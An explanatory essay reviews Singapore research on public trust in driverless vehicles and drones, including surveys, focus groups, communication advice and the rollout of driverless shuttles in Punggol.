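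As coverage of risk grows, attention to news could stay linked to explainability but lose its link to support. For example, an article on why a drone crashed may explain its sensors better than any advertisement does, so readers would find the AI more explainable but trust its performance less. Readers may also interpret the same coverage differently. In a national survey of American adults, *In AI We Trust* found that the link between people's media diets and their trust in those responsible for AI differed between liberals and conservatives. If attention raises support in one group and lowers it in another, the average effect across the country could be near zero. Cheung and Ho warn that their delivery drone results may not hold in countries with less trust in institutions and less regulated media.

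News about driverless vehicles in Singapore has also changed since 2023. *Punggol residents concerned about AV safety after two near misses* (2026), published by the Singapore broadcaster CNA in November, reported that a driverless vehicle had nearly hit a schoolgirl crossing a road. Parents of young children were especially worried, though residents were open to the trials continuing. A month later, CNA's *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA's first report* (2026) covered the first safety report from the Land Transport Authority, which said that no incident had caused injury or death. Residents who follow this news closely learn both that the vehicles make mistakes and that nobody has yet been hurt, and the 2023 survey answers give little basis for predicting which will influence them more.

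## What the public expects of regulators and developers, and how to communicate with it

### How people react to messages about safety

Ho's experiment with blog posts, published in February 2021, tested how people respond to good and bad news about driverless cars. According to Tech Xplore, 1,006 Singaporeans read positive and negative posts on three subjects: safety, jobs and the economy, and the data that the cars collect. The team chose these subjects by analysing reports in *The Straits Times*, a Singapore newspaper. After reading the posts, respondents rated driverless cars on five pairs of words, such as "foolish/wise" and "dangerous/safe", and said how much they supported the cars.

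People who read about the dangers took a less favourable view, even when they also read a positive post about well-paid new jobs or a car that remembers its owner's schedule. Because the bad news was about safety and the good news was about other subjects, this comparison alone can't show whether safety matters more to people than jobs or whether bad news affects them more than good news. Ho adds that safety messages had a stronger effect than economic ones, which suggests that the subject matters. She also reports that people formed stronger attitudes when the posts agreed and more neutral ones when the posts contradicted each other.

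Part of the effect may come from the questions. A post about the dangers of driverless cars would almost automatically lower the cars' rating on "dangerous/safe", and none of the word pairs was about jobs.

It is not entirely clear whether these were the same people as in the 2018 survey. Tech Xplore calls them "the same sample", and the number is identical. But it also reports that the team drew its three topics from news published between 2015 and 2020, which would put the experiment at least two years after the survey. The team is unlikely to have persuaded all 1,006 people to return. More likely, the news dates are wrong, in which case the survey and the experiment share their respondents, and anything unusual about that sample affects both.

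### What people want from those in charge

People in the experiment could react only to subjects the researchers had chosen, but focus groups let participants raise their own. For *Trustworthiness of Policymakers, Technology Developers, and Media Organizations*, Goh and Ho (2024) held six groups in July and August 2023 with 56 people aged 21 to 77. Drivers and non-drivers met separately. Each group watched a video on AI in vehicles, then discussed for two hours what would make policymakers, developers and media organisations trustworthy.

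Goh and Ho sorted the answers under ability, benevolence and integrity, the three headings that Ho's team also used for trust in drone engineers. They added new headings for answers that did not fit.

| Quality | Policymakers | Technology developers | Media organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Technical knowledge, skill in making policy | Knowledge, qualifications, vision, products that work | Knowledge of AI; balanced, critical, thorough, varied, persuasive and objective content |
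| Benevolence | Putting road users' safety before profit | Data security, low costs, after-sales service, plain language | Serving the public's information needs, especially those of older and disabled people |
| Integrity | Accountability, objectiveness, rigour, transparency | Accountability, objectiveness, promptness, rigour, transparency | Accountability, independence, objectiveness, promptness, rigour, transparency |
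| Added headings | Public communication, collaboration | Public communication, collaboration, acclaim (wealth and reputation) | Affiliation (ties with developers) |

Participants wanted policymakers to be transparent by admitting failures at once and declaring conflicts of interest. Accountability meant not looking for a scapegoat after a crash, and only non-drivers raised it when discussing policymakers. Public communication included asking people for their views as well as informing them, and for developers it also included offering test rides. Participants valued wealth in a company because a rich one would still be around in ten or twenty years. Goh and Ho suspect that participants were thinking of a local company that had recently stopped developing driverless vehicles because of the cost.

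Some of the headings rest on weaker evidence than others. "Affiliation" comes from one non-driver, who thought that partnerships with developers would make reporting more rigorous. Many participants wanted media organisations to be independent or to declare paid partnerships. A newspaper that grew close to developers because of one participant's suggestion might well lose the trust of everyone else.

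Fifty-six volunteers can't show how common each expectation is in Singapore, and Goh and Ho did not set out to measure that. People asked what makes an organisation trustworthy also tend to produce a long list, since adding another virtue is easy. Still, the focus group participants cared a good deal about honesty, whereas in the passenger drone survey only trust in the engineers' ability was associated with willingness to fly.

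*To embrace or not to embrace?* (Chng, Anowar and Cheah, 2021), a study by a separate team, found two of the same demands through a survey and a citizen debate in Singapore. People wanted clarity about liability and assurance that testing was rigorous. Where the law on liability is unclear, as it was for delivery drones in 2023, lawmakers have to settle who is liable before anyone can explain it to the public.

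### Differences between the groups

In *Explicating multiple dimensions of public's and technology developers' mental models*, Ho and Goh (2025) compared how drivers, non-drivers and technology developers picture the risks and benefits of AI in vehicles. A mental model is a person's understanding of how something works and what it will lead to. In seven focus groups, participants of all three kinds expected benefits from driverless transport services, but they saw the technological and societal risks differently. Developers who respond to people's worries by listing benefits may therefore be telling them what they already believe.

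These discussions almost certainly overlap with those reported by Goh and Ho, because both papers come from the same project. The two papers are best read as one study with two sets of questions. Ho and Goh describe the participants in *Trustworthiness of AI for autonomous vehicles* as 56 members of the public and nine academics and developers, which would fit six public groups and one expert group.

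The public participants wanted AI that works accurately and consistently, calls for medical help in an emergency, and can explain its decisions. Drivers also wanted it to produce accident reports to help settle who was liable. The experts correctly expected the public to care about reliability, explainability and human control. One developer added that AI can easily brake hard or change lanes abruptly, but that passengers used to gentler driving will trust it less if it does.

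Participants wanted a human to have control just before an accident, which is hard to arrange in a driverless shuttle. If nobody on board can drive, a stop button or a remote operator may be the closest substitute.

In February and March 2022, Ho and her graduate student Tan Wenqi held nine other groups with 60 parents of young children, older adults, and people with disabilities that affect walking. Tan and Ho compared 21 older adults with 20 people with disabilities and found that the two groups saw different barriers to driverless public transport, valued it differently and wanted different kinds of communication about it, according to NTU Singapore's *New pub on autonomous vehicles in Travel Behav & Soc (with Tan)*. Public discussion in Singapore, however, often presents older and disabled people together as the natural beneficiaries of this transport.

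A 30-year-old wheelchair user who books everything by phone might worry about boarding without a driver's help, while a fit 75-year-old man might worry only about the booking app. A single leaflet for "the elderly and disabled" would probably serve both badly. But both groups felt that the designers had in mind a passenger who is young, not disabled and keen on technology.

### Ho's advice and the evidence for it

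Ho advises governments and developers to address safety, give people ways to raise their concerns, speak through trusted scientists and authorities, and explain how the AI works.

The advice to address safety has the best support because it rests on an experiment. However, the main result concerns bad news, and reassurance may not raise people's opinions as much as bad news lowers them. Addressing safety also means protecting vehicles from hackers as well as preventing collisions. *Inevitable or Not*, Whalen-Bridge's chapter on how Singapore talks about driverless vehicles, cites a survey by the insurer AIG in which 78% of Singapore respondents were concerned about hackers taking control of them. Only 32% of Singapore drivers thought that driverless cars would be safer than the average driver.

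Participants in the 2022 focus groups asked for channels to raise concerns and for proof that driverless vehicles were safe and reliable. Ho adds that governments should consult the public even after all safety measures are in place, especially on moral questions. Her studies don't test whether consultation raises support, but there are reasons to consult even if it doesn't. People who share a road with the vehicles bear some of the risk whether or not they support them, and an operator may learn something it needs to know from a parent's complaint about a dangerous crossing.

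The advice to speak through scientists and authorities relies on the 2023 survey, in which people who trusted these sources were more supportive of delivery drones. This finding doesn't show that a message would persuade more people if it came from a minister instead of a company. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same message but attributing it to different sources.

The focus groups, which asked for explainability, and the survey results on passenger drones both support the advice to explain the AI. However, real explanations do not always raise trust. A developer who owes passengers an account of how the vehicle works should still give one, but should not count on it to raise their trust.

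Ho also advises communicators to keep releasing new information in small pieces rather than try to be first with the news. She reasons that the effects of framing (how a message presents its subject) do not last, and that gradual information causes less cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of encountering facts that contradict one's beliefs. This is plausible, but an experiment in which people read blog posts and then answer questions is poor evidence about the effects of months of communication.

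### Raising trust and deserving it

In 2024 Ho said policymakers could use positive news reporting to shape public perceptions. Two years later, Cheung and Ho warned that persuasion can backfire in the long run if people see it as manipulative, because they lose confidence in the source. They added that acceptance without understanding may raise ethical problems.

The two positions are compatible if the good news is true and the bad news is disclosed too. A transport ministry may fairly publicise a year without injuries, but it would be manipulating people if it kept quiet about that year's near misses, even if nobody noticed. The warning about backfiring doesn't cover manipulation that nobody detects, so the objection in that case has to be ethical. The Land Transport Authority did better in its first safety report, which disclosed the incidents as well.

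Cheung and Ho suggest that if information must come from a company, communicators might delay naming the source, because a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) found that delay can reduce the damage done by low credibility. They hope people would then judge the information more objectively. This suggestion is harder to defend, because they also think the public discounts business leaders for their commercial interests, and those interests are a good reason to read a safety claim with care. A reader who learns in the last paragraph that the drone's manufacturer supplied all the figures may feel tricked. The suggestion also conflicts with the focus groups' demand that media organisations declare paid partnerships.

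According to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation and Trust*, the driverless vehicle industry tries to build public trust partly so that regulators will let companies manage their own testing and deployment. If this strategy succeeded, public trust would weaken the oversight that gives people reason to trust the vehicles.

The qualities the focus groups named are a better standard for judging regulators and developers than the level of public trust, because outsiders can check many of them. A journalist can find out whether a developer publishes its test results, whether a regulator has declared its conflicts of interest, and whether either promptly admitted its last failure. Two of the named qualities, wealth and reputation, are poor standards because a rich and famous company can still build an unsafe car.

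Simply calling an AI system trustworthy may achieve little. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then asked them to evaluate three scenarios involving AI in cars. The choice of word made no significant difference to their evaluations.

### Beyond vehicles

Advice based on vehicles may not suit other uses of AI. In *Navigating Public Opinion on AI in Singapore*, Trajano, Seet and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,014 adult residents online in May 2024 for NTU's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS). About 65% agreed that AI will be used for good and 51% that it will be used to cause harm, so at least 15% agreed with both. When asked whether AI can be trusted ethically, 38% were neutral and another 38% somewhat agreed that it can.

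When Trajano and colleagues asked respondents to list ways AI will cause harm, 46% of the answers concerned cybersecurity threats such as scams. People use AI to cause these harms deliberately, whereas a driverless car can injure someone without anyone intending it. Evidence that the car works well would reassure a nervous passenger, but similar evidence about AI would not reassure someone afraid of scams, because a scammer's AI is more dangerous if it works well.

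Trajano and colleagues suggest, in line with the knowledge deficit model, that fear of AI probably stems from a lack of knowledge. Their results fit this explanation poorly, because education was the strongest predictor of recognising AI's potential for harm, and people with advanced degrees were the most aware of it. Teaching the public about AI might therefore make people warier, and that wariness may be justified.

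*Ethical Engagement and Public Support for AI Governance in Singapore* (Cayabyab and Trajano, 2026) is a further analysis of the same May 2024 survey. Respondents answered questions about how much they reflect on right and wrong in everyday decisions, and those with higher scores were more supportive of AI research, AI use and, most strongly, AI regulation. Older people also favoured regulation more. The scores depend on people's own accounts of how ethical they are, and a habit of agreeing with survey statements may have inflated the links.

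Even so, the result matters for interpreting Ho's surveys. The questions on support for delivery drones did not cover regulation, and people can want both the technology and strict control of it. A government that took support for the drones as a wish for lighter rules could be badly mistaken.

### Beyond Singapore

Cheung and Ho expect trust in authorities to predict support less well in countries where people distrust the authorities. A study from Taiwan, which they cite to show that trust in government matters, gives some reason to doubt this. For *Impacts of Attitudes Toward Government and Corporations on Public Trust*, Chen and Wen (2020) surveyed 1,009 people in 2019, recruited mainly through Facebook and a student forum, with an average age of 28. Respondents' average trust in government was only 2.53 out of 5, but those who trusted the government more also trusted AI more (β = 0.29),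 after controlling for trust in corporations and attention to news.

A factor such as trust in government can predict attitudes just as well where its average level is low, but the advice that follows is different. If most people trust the government, a minister's endorsement of delivery drones will reach a receptive audience, but if most people distrust it, the same endorsement might leave them unmoved or even put them off.

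As Chen and Wen print them, the three questions measuring "AI trust" in the Taiwanese study ask about the AI science community, such as whether its information is trustworthy. The result therefore concerns trust in AI's scientists more than trust in AI. Three of the questions on government also have the same wording, with "government" in place of the scientists. Similar wording tends to produce similar answers, so the link is probably somewhat inflated.

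Singapore's news media also differ from those of many other countries. Whalen-Bridge analysed 51 articles on driverless vehicles in Singapore, published between January 2014 and March 2021, and found that most covered the views or activities of the government or companies, while few covered public opinion. Officials who promote a technology in such coverage are rarely contradicted. In Ho's experiment, contradictory posts left readers more neutral, so in countries where officials are contradicted more often, positive reporting might have less effect than the Singapore surveys suggest.

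### Punggol

Driverless shuttles have carried the public in Punggol, a residential town in north-eastern Singapore, since 2026. People there can now judge the technology from experience, which few if any of Ho's survey respondents had. In Hype Singapore's *I Brought My Grandma to Ride an* (2026), a writer takes their grandmother on a driverless ride in Singapore and describes a comparison that made the technology feel "less alien". One lifestyle article is weak evidence, but Trajano and colleagues likewise found that people who used AI more often trusted its ethics more.

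That finding could also mean that people who already trust AI are more willing to use it. Any survey of shuttle passengers would have the same problem, because they chose to ride. Residents who cross the road in front of the shuttles also have experience with them, but didn't choose it. Researchers could survey both groups repeatedly and compare them with people in a similar town without shuttles. They could also ask about what the focus groups thought important: whether the operator admitted its near misses, who took responsibility for them, and whether anyone replied when a parent complained.
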